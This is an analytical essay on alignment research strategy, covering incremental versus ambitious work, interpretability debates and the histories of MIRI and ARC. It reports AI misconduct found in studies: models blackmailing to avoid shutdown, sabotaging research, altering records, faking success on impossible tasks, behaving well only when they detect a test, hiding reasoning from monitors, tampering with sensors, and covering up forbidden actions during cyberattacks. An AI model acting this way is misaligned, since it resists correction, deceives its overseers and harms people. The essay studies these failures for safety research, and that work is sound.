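Wentworth also describes Carol, who notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. She briefly wonders how to do without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may say that she is making useful marginal progress, or that her work will help align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. These are two of the main arguments for incremental work, and Wentworth treats them here as rationalisations. He thinks any progress on the hard problems takes roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, and that the field has mostly recruited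 people without it.

The story of Alice and Bob explains why a field might concentrate on easy problems even if they were useless. It doesn't show that they are useless, and Wentworth acknowledges that they could be the right problems. He assumes they mostly aren't, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. The postmortem is therefore a good reason to distrust popularity as a sign that a research direction is valuable, but it provides little evidence about the value of any particular direction.

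His essay on marginal progress goes further towards explaining why small results might fail to add up. In its example, seven friends are planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without online maps. While one works out the main route, the others try to help. One plans a route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, and another finds a petrol station in Paso Robles. The main route turns out to be Interstate 5, which misses all three places, so their work is wasted.

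In Wentworth's road-trip analogy, two friends do help. One buys snacks, which are useful on any route. The other sees that only a couple of roads cross the mountains north of Los Angeles, and plans the last stretch from each of them. Wentworth concludes that a contribution to a side problem will be "completely worthless" unless it fits whatever solution people eventually find to the central problem.

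One commenter replied that betting on a particular route can make sense. Suppose a result is worth 1 unit if the field takes the route it was designed for, and a more general result is worth 0.4 on any route. If the specific route is 65% likely, the specific result has an expected value of 0.65 and is the better choice. If there are 20 equally likely routes, its expected value is only 0.05, and the general result is better. Wentworth accepted the point for cases where people know the odds that well, but said the hard case is when nobody knows what the options are.

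Another commenter pointed out that some work can be valuable without being part of the final solution. A method that stops working on superintelligent systems might still prevent a disaster long enough for someone else to solve the central problem. Incremental work of this kind doesn't have to accumulate, as long as it keeps working until then.

### Whether the central problem is already solved

Wentworth and Greenblatt disagreed about whether alignment still has a central problem of this kind. Wentworth responded to the examples of medicine and chess by arguing that small steps work in such fields because somebody has already solved the big problem. Greenblatt replied that people often can't tell whether this has happened. Many AI researchers didn't recognise that deep learning had solved the central problem of their field, and some may still not. If alignment is in a similar position, ordinary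 improvements to existing methods could be enough, and the people making them might not know it.

A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's postmortem developed the same comparison. Critics used to say that neural networks only matched patterns and made no progress towards real understanding. The criticism was reasonable, since even recent networks struggled with basic reasoning, but the networks turned out to be a big step towards general intelligence. Wentworth objected that in alignment the most popular work is bad, not just most of it. The participant answered that this had been true of AI as well, because academics paid little attention to some of the papers that later proved most important.

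The comparison shows that work can advance a hard problem without seeming to address it. However, how well language models predicted text gave researchers a good measure of whether the models were improving. A researcher who trains a model to be more honest can test its answers, but has no comparable measure of how it would behave if it could escape human control.

Greenblatt thought that using current methods carefully and experimenting a lot might reduce the risk from handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and he was open to a considerably lower figure. Wentworth found this hard to imagine, because he could think of almost no current technique that would plausibly work on far more intelligent systems. In terms of the model above, Greenblatt expects *r* to stay fairly high until AI systems can take over the research, while Wentworth expects it to fall to almost zero at some point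 before superintelligence.

### When trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argued that people will probably survive if they can align AI by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong. He concluded that research should focus on the cases where this process fails.

Wentworth argues that incremental research can fail because people hide problems from themselves. In his example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks that training on human feedback hides problems in a similar way, because it favours mistakes that human judges overlook. Testing can also miss a danger that takes decades to appear, as happened with leaded petrol.

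One weakness of his conclusion is that even if incremental work by trial and error could prevent disaster, too few people might do it. Fields also differ by degrees in how quickly and accurately they get feedback, and researchers can sometimes restate a problem so that it is easier to test. The case for focusing on hidden failures is strongest if companies will fix the visible ones anyway.

### Small steps and paradigm shifts

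A paradigm shift replaces a field's basic concepts or methods. The alignment researcher Leo Gao has set out several possibilities for how much such shifts depend on incremental work. Small advances might contribute nothing, or they might help only by attracting money and people. Most shifts might instead begin when someone attempts a small improvement and discovers something deeper, or they might be impossible until small advances have laid the foundations. A field that needs a new paradigm should fund mostly long shots if small advances contribute nothing, but it should fund a lot of incremental work if shifts grow out of small improvements, because nobody can tell beforehand which project will lead to one.

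The history of the steam engine supports the view that small advances can lay foundations. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 cooled steam inside a cylinder to create a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down. About 50 years later, James Watt realised that repeatedly heating and cooling the same cylinder wasted fuel, so he added a separate vessel to condense the steam. Better metalworking later made high-pressure engines practical.

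In 1824, Sadi Carnot studied what these engines had in common and showed that an engine's efficiency has a limit that depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In modern terms, the limit is

1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot),

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and releases heat at 20 °C (293 kelvin) can turn at most 21% of the heat into work. Carnot's analysis helped to found thermodynamics, which Rudolf Diesel later used to design a different kind of engine.

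A century of tinkering with steam engines led to a theory that then changed what people could build. But Newcomen relied on earlier discoveries about vacuums and air pressure, so science also shaped the engineering. Engineers could also measure how much coal an engine burned for the water it pumped, so they could tell whether each change was an improvement. And it took 112 years to get from Newcomen's engine to Carnot's theory, while some alignment researchers expect superintelligence within three years.

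Small advances don't always last long enough to lead to a theory. People found several ways to prevent scurvy and then forgot many of them, because nobody understood why they worked.

### Training on the test and training for the reasons

An experiment at Anthropic gives direct evidence on whether safety results carry over to new situations. The company had found that models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

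| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of near-copies, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these near-copies with better reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

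The advice conversations resembled the tests much less than the near-copies did. In the tests, the AI faces a dilemma and can act on it with software tools, whereas in the advice conversations a person has the dilemma and the AI only talks. Yet training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much near-copy material. It also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour, where training on near-copies gave no improvement.

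Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, shows why the difference matters. Anthropic trained it on near-copies of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model not trained on the near-copies. This resembles what Wentworth's software executive achieved with the dashboard. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

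The quality of the reasoning seems to have been crucial. Claude rewrote each draft answer in the advice conversations to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Few of these resembled the tests, yet the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

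These results are encouraging for the view that incremental work adds up, since an improvement that takes fairly few resources can help well beyond the situations it was designed for. They also show that two methods can score the same on a test but differ greatly in how useful they are elsewhere, so a field that counts only test scores could accumulate the wrong methods. The team doesn't fully understand why some of its methods work and has no systematic evidence about how they will perform on much more capable models.

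Anthropic later found other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a code change. Finding these failures in simulations gave developers a chance to fix them before they caused harm, as the case for incremental research requires. But the failures also showed that serious problems remained elsewhere despite success on the blackmail tests.

### Errors that accumulate unnoticed

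Incremental research can also accumulate mistakes, especially if AI systems do most of it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next is safe. They argue that even if the agents are not secretly sabotaging the work, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

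The trouble comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways, such as deciding what an honesty test shows about a much stronger model. If developers train agents to win human approval on these tasks, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

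Even correct papers can add up to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20% beforehand and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose that they all rely on one theory of how models behave, that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, and that the papers show nothing if it is. The chance of scheming is then

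0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2%,

which is about 80 times higher. More papers of the same kind can never bring it below 2%, so the only way to make further progress is to test the theory or find evidence that doesn't depend on it.

Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes, and other sciences have usually recovered from them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon it. Physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but if an alignment assessment is wrong, a developer may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The risk also compounds over generations. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60%.

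*Training AI to Do Alignment Research We Don't Already Know How to Do* summarises a related worry of Yudkowsky and Wentworth as "garbage-in, garbage-out". The worry is that humans would be training AI systems to do research that humans can't do themselves. Grading an answer is often easier than producing one, but perhaps not much easier in alignment, where experts have argued about basic questions for years without settling them.

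Bowkis and colleagues make an argument about such errors but do not measure how often they occur. They do cite evidence that AI agents misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. The testers could easily catch those failures because they knew the tasks were impossible.

To find out how many subtler errors get through, they propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents finished research projects too recent to be in their training data and comparing the agents' conclusions with the known answers. Errors planted on purpose might differ from the ones an agent makes by accident, so a good result on the first test would be more convincing if agents also did well on the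 second.

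## The dispute in interpretability over full understanding and nearer goals

Mechanistic interpretability began with one of the most ambitious aims in alignment, to explain completely how a neural network works. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from that aim. Four days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published a defence of it. Both sides know the methods well and had seen much the same results, so ignorance of the field can't explain their disagreement.

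### What complete reverse-engineering would mean

A neural network is a long series of calculations on lists of numbers. Training sets some of these numbers, called parameters, which stay fixed while the model runs. The model computes others, called activations, for each input. Anyone with a copy of the model can print all of these numbers, but the printout won't show why the model gave a particular answer. *The Story So Far*, an explainer from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes language models as "grown, not built".

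In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared the aim of interpretability to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). To do this completely, researchers would have to identify every concept the model represents (its "features"), work out how earlier features combine to produce later ones (its "circuits"), and show that nothing important is left over.

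That last requirement is the hardest, and it may matter most for safety. If a model has a hidden objective, the relevant calculations could be a tiny part of the network, and an explanation that covers 95% of it could miss them. With a complete explanation, developers could look for dishonesty directly and perhaps foresee problems in models that nobody has built yet. These potential benefits attracted many people to the approach even though it was unlikely to succeed.

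### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers first looked at individual neurons, but they couldn't make sense of many of them. One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron belongs to many unrelated patterns.

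A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to untangle these patterns. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity that ideally stands for one concept, and each *f* is how strongly that concept is present. The dictionary may have many times more entries than the network has neurons, but only a few should be active at once. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

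‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ),

where *x̂* is the rebuilt version of *x* and no *f* can be negative. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many entries. A larger λ gives shorter, more readable descriptions that leave more out.

It is easy to underestimate how much reconstructions of a model's activations leave out. In 2024, Bushnaq pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with the best available reconstruction usually made a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit would require replacing activations at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

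Researchers often reported a more favorable measure, the share of "loss recovered". Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 10 if one layer's activations are all set to zero, and is 2.2 if they are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder recovers 7.8 of the 8 points, or 97.5%, which sounds nearly perfect. But suppose that 1.7 of the original 2.0 is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and that ten times as much computing power cuts the avoidable part by 30%. The reconstruction then raises the avoidable part from 0.3 to 0.5, which is like training the model with about one twenty-seventh of the computing power.

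Gao largely agreed with Bushnaq and called the usual measure misleading. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, found the criticism plausible but thought the conversion to computing power would be difficult in practice. He added that nobody knew how to evaluate sparse autoencoders. More than a year before their public disagreement, Gao and Nanda already agreed that the usual measure was a poor guide.

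### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that their team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team improved the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and learned that the method still worked on very large models. But in about the first six months it learned little about its original question, whether autoencoders could provide a readable description of any activation. A perfect reconstruction would have been a great success, but nobody could say how useful a smaller error was, or how small it had to be.

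The team learned more once it applied the tools to specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from an autoencoder's readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at "unlearning", or removing particular knowledge from a model. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

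The approximation error also showed no sign of disappearing. Larger autoencoders found new concepts in what smaller ones had missed, so the error was not just noise. Other obstacles had little to do with autoencoders. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate ("self-repair"), which hides the disabled part's role. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use software tools, so researchers have far more to explain than a single prediction.

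The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. A group led by Jack Lindsey took a pattern of activity associated with being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations:

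*h*′ = *h* − α*v*,

where *h* is the original activation, *v* is the pattern and α sets how much of it to remove. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The best *v* came from comparing the model's activity on just one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

If *v* also contains something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might create the problem instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check. If they are right, the example shows that a very incomplete understanding of a model can restore a safety test that has stopped working. The example is weaker evidence for choosing projects by proxy task, because Lindsey's group didn't begin with one. They wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed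 people more often. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao compares the two approaches to two ways of fixing software. A programmer can print a few values and guess from them what is wrong, or use a debugger to see what the program is doing at each step. People who switch to the debugger often find that several of their assumptions were false. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that this matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model is well-meaning or that it is only pretending to be.

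Gao's other main reason is that AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, will probably look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works can judge whether it will survive a change of design, or at least has a better chance of being warned before it fails. Otherwise they have to wait and see. Gao says that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

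He also argues that progress on ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can replace a feature with a written explanation of when it should be active, and check whether the model still performs as well. They can also delete everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Every current method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and tighten them as methods improve.

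The clearest progress he cites is that circuits have become smaller. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to…". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. The explanation also left out a whole class of other components. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their circuits are some 250 times smaller, and a person can often understand one fully in a day.

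The comparison overstates the newer work's advantage, because the 2022 team explained an existing model while Gao's team trained new ones to have few connections. Gao acknowledges this, and also that the method itself can't scale to the most capable models. He guesses it could be extended to existing models, and hopes that fully understanding a version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, would help researchers learn how to build an understandable GPT-2. He isn't sure full understanding is possible, but thinks few results would be more valuable.

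### Whether anyone could understand a whole model

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal made sense. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about a model, it is unattainable, because the model contains too much detail about the world for anyone to hold in their head. Gao might reply that the person can answer one question at a time by looking up the relevant parts. But being certain of the answer would still require knowing the whole model, to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes it.

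The remaining goal is to find explanations that are much more reliable than those from other methods but fall short of proof. The commenter had been more hopeful about this until self-repair and similar effects made it difficult in practice, and wondered why anyone would still call such a modest aim ambitious.

This is a good objection to promising certainty, but much of Gao's case doesn't depend on certainty. Engineers can find out why a passenger aircraft crashed even though nobody knows every detail of how it works. The objection is more serious for a model that is trying to hide something, because the faults in an aircraft aren't deliberately hidden from investigators.

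Another commenter thought pragmatic methods have a lower ceiling for that reason. If developers train a model until an internal warning signal disappears, the model may learn to misbehave without triggering it. A deeper explanation might let them correct the cause of the misbehaviour instead.

### Discoveries that nobody could have planned

Richard Ngo criticised the DeepMind team from the opposite direction. He was sceptical of asking how a project will help AGI go well, or whether it will prove useful within ten years, because he expected such questions to steer people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo also thought that much of the safety field was no longer trying to solve alignment, though he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than the work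 he mainly criticised.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind whom Nanda and colleagues credit with shaping their views, objected. He wanted Ngo to acknowledge that many people sincerely believe smaller advances can greatly reduce the risk, and said that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from such advances.

Newton and Darwin, like the prize-winners in the citation studies, are examples chosen because they succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate how often undirected curiosity succeeds. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected science might produce more of the most important insights, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They reply that persevering with a great idea is easier than telling which ideas are great. They also set a low bar for a proxy task. Correctly predicting the effect of changing part of a network can be enough, and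 a curious scientist would probably want to test such a prediction anyway.

### Odds, time and measurement

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely ambitious work is to succeed in the time available. Suppose full understanding has a 10% chance of success with ten more years of work and almost none with less. Success would be worth 30 units, compared with 0.9 for a pragmatic project. A researcher who thinks there is a 60% chance of having ten years should value the ambitious project at 0.6 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.8 and choose it. One who agrees about the science but puts the chance of having ten years at 15% should value it at 0.45 and choose the pragmatic project.

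The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. One of Gao's supporters considers an agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. If AI systems could do most of that work in two years, the researchers in the example would have much less to disagree about.

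The strength of Gao's argument about lasting knowledge also depends on when AGI arrives. Nanda and colleagues expect that if it arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will resemble current language models, so methods that suit those models may be good enough. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for the ambitious bet both by making knowledge that outlasts today's designs less valuable and by leaving less time to acquire it.

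Both sides want experiments that could prove them wrong, but they would measure success differently. Gao would judge an explanation by how well it accounts for the network's behaviour, while the DeepMind team would judge it by whether it helps with another task, such as extracting a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. An explanation could do well on Gao's measure and still be useless, and a lie detector could pass the DeepMind team's test by catching only models that openly plan to lie.

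Both approaches also have to guard against explanations of things that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that many popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which haven't learned anything. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that, using standard statistics, found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Testing each method on an untrained network would be an easy safeguard for either approach.

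The two camps disagree less about what the field should do. Nanda and colleagues call reverse-engineering one bet among several and say that it should continue. The commenter who thought full understanding unattainable likes most of the ambitious agendas and definitely wants them in the field's portfolio. Nanda and Lindsey both commented on drafts of Gao's post. The camps dispute which kind of work the next researcher should take up, and nobody has good numbers on that. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of safety research, estimates that the area has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers, and Nanda and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether it is overcrowded.

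They think researchers drift towards curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it. Gao thinks researchers avoid the strictest tests because the results look less impressive. Both could be right, in which case the field has too much loose exploration and too little rigorous reverse-engineering.

Dan Hendrycks, a longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability, said the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had left the field out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because he was sceptical of it. A doubt recorded before the results is better evidence that the bet was poor than one voiced afterwards, though most long shots disappoint, including good ones.

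### What 2026 added

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a post about models that nobody had yet interpreted, even though they had fewer than 1,500 parameters. GPT-1, which Gao hopes to see explained in full, had about 117 million. One of Gao's commenters had proposed understanding one-layer models completely before moving on to larger ones, and *AlgZoo* suggests that even this first step could be hard. Gao's plan could still succeed, because a large network that researchers design to be readable may be easier to explain than a tiny one that isn't designed that way.

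Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, now thinks that he and others misread it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) returns to an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. After he made ordinary improvements to the model's design, without changing its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function. His 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

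If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years trying to separate features that were mostly separate already, and the disappointing record of sparse autoencoders is weak evidence about the odds of understanding networks directly. Many separate projects relied on superposition, so one wrong assumption could have misdirected all of them. But he calls his view a working hypothesis, his percentages depend on what counts as one job, and his employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools. Knowing what a neuron responds to is also only the first step in explaining what the network does with that information.

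Goodfire reports in a companion post, which testingthewaters summarises, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. By the same rough conversion as before, a model with a loss of 2.0 would perform as if trained with about a third of the computing power. That is much better than the autoencoder in the earlier example, though still not a complete account. OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

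Partial understanding has become more useful too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned also did better with the tool than without it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, much as it does for sparse autoencoders, but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

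In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from its long-term focus on fully understanding how networks work. Over the previous year, it had put more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still did basic science on how models think and generalise.

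Several of Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs now. Claude models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. They may learn less from its written reasoning than they used to, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. This weakens one part of the DeepMind team's advice, to try reading a model's reasoning before anything more elaborate, but it makes practical tools for looking inside models more urgent.

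Two of the largest companies' teams have shifted towards nearer goals, so ambitious work is probably less crowded than when Nanda and colleagues argued that the next researcher should be pragmatic. If Anthropic's team moved mainly because its skills were needed elsewhere, someone else has reason to take up the ambitious work. But if the team moved because its members had come to expect failure, newcomers should lower their own estimates of the odds of success before taking it up.

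## How other ambitious alignment agendas have fared

Mechanistic interpretability is one of several ambitious agendas in alignment. Other researchers have tried to work out what rational agency is, to predict a network's behaviour without running it, and to prove that AI systems are safe. The results of these attempts are the closest thing the field has to a base rate for how often its long shots succeed.

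Long shots usually fail, so counting successes would be an unfair test. We can learn more by asking what each group set out to do, what it produced, what its members say about it now, and whether the work was a reasonable bet at the time. The last question is the hardest because people who know an outcome tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did. Documents written before the outcome was known are better evidence, but the field has few of them.

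### Agent foundations at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but he decided that he was completely wrong. MIRI dates its turn to alignment to around 2003. In 2013 it took its present name and made agent foundations its main research.

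Textbook theories of rational choice describe an agent that is separate from its world and can work out every consequence of what it knows. A real AI system is part of the world, has limited computing power and may have to reason about copies of itself. MIRI wanted mathematics that would hold for real systems, so that people could design a very capable one and know what it would do.

The best-known result is logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of π should think it 50% likely to be even. Logical induction treats such probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

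In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had four technical advisers and eight academics review five of MIRI's recent results. One of the funder's staff also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000.

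MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. If it was right, the low marks are weak evidence about the research. At the funder's request, the reviewers also mostly assessed work by newer staff.

The advisers' view of relevance has held up better. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Suppose that in 2016 a researcher gave that scenario a 30% chance, and thought agent foundations would be worth nothing if it happened and 3 units if it didn't. The work then had an expected value of 2.1, well above the 0.9 of the safe project in the worked example. If the researcher had raised the chance to 90% by 2024, the expected value would have fallen to 0.3, well below the safe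 project's, even if every theorem was still correct and interesting. So the bet could have been reasonable for someone who doubted that deep learning would lead to transformative AI soon.

A very positive review of logical induction, by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation, changed the funder's mind within about a year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years. Most of the advisers' arguments still left the funder sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, which is the usual argument for a long shot. The influence of a single review suggests that there was little evidence for judging the research.

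MIRI (2024) announced in June that the agent foundations team would leave the institute. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work yielding significant results in time. Abram Demski, one of the team's researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month.

In a 2025 discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, a current employee, speaking for himself, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. That is a real achievement, but smaller than what the team was aiming for.

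### MIRI's undisclosed programme

In 2017 MIRI started a more engineering-heavy programme. Companies train AI by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's parameters until it performs well, and nobody designs the reasoning that results. MIRI hoped to find different foundations for building AI whose thinking was transparent from the start. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI asked software engineers to join and explained why it would no longer share most of its research by default.

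At the end of 2019, MIRI still felt that it was making steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. They thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

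Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor implementation, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, which makes it hard for anyone else to learn from the failure. Suppose the three explanations are equally likely, and a new team would have a 3% chance of success if the cause was poor implementation and none otherwise. A second attempt then has a 1% chance, about the same as the long shot in the worked example. If MIRI had shown that the theory was flawed, the chance would be zero, and nobody would need to spend years finding that out. Outsiders can't narrow down the cause because most of the work is still unpublished.

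For the same reason, outsiders can't say much about whether the bet was wise. The odds were probably very low from the start, because any success would have had to compete with gradient descent, which had far more people and money behind it. But MIRI was trying something that almost nobody else was, and it stopped after about four years instead of continuing out of loyalty. The employee who praised agent foundations also described a speculative, many-person research push in 2020 and 2021 as "absolutely the right bet", though it produced essentially nothing. He may have meant the end of this programme or a separate project.

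The table shows how MIRI's spending compares with its focus.

| Year | Main focus | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Agent foundations | $1.65 million |
| 2020 | Undisclosed research | $7.7 million |
| 2022 | Looking for a new plan | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | Public communication and policy | About $7.1 million |

In 2023 MIRI prioritised policy and communication because it had lost hope that a technical solution would arrive in time and found the public more receptive than it expected. MIRI (2025) told donors that by the end of 2025 it was supporting little technical alignment research of its own. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it has since roughly tripled its reserves. The largest gift was $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. MIRI has continued beyond the end of both its major research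 programmes, and donors now support it mostly for other work.

### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out its first major problem, eliciting latent knowledge, in 2021. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the AI may register that the diamond is gone while people still see it on the screen. Developers could train the AI to answer questions about the diamond, but they can only mark answers they can check. The AI could therefore learn to say what a person watching the screen would believe, which earns the same marks as telling the truth as long as the camera is accurate.

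ARC hoped to detect such cases by explaining why a model normally gives good answers, then noticing when a good-looking answer came about in some other way. That requires a precise account of what an explanation is. In 2022 ARC proposed "heuristic arguments", careful mathematical estimates that fall short of proof. ARC researcher Mark Xu discussed both ideas on the podcast AXRP (2023).

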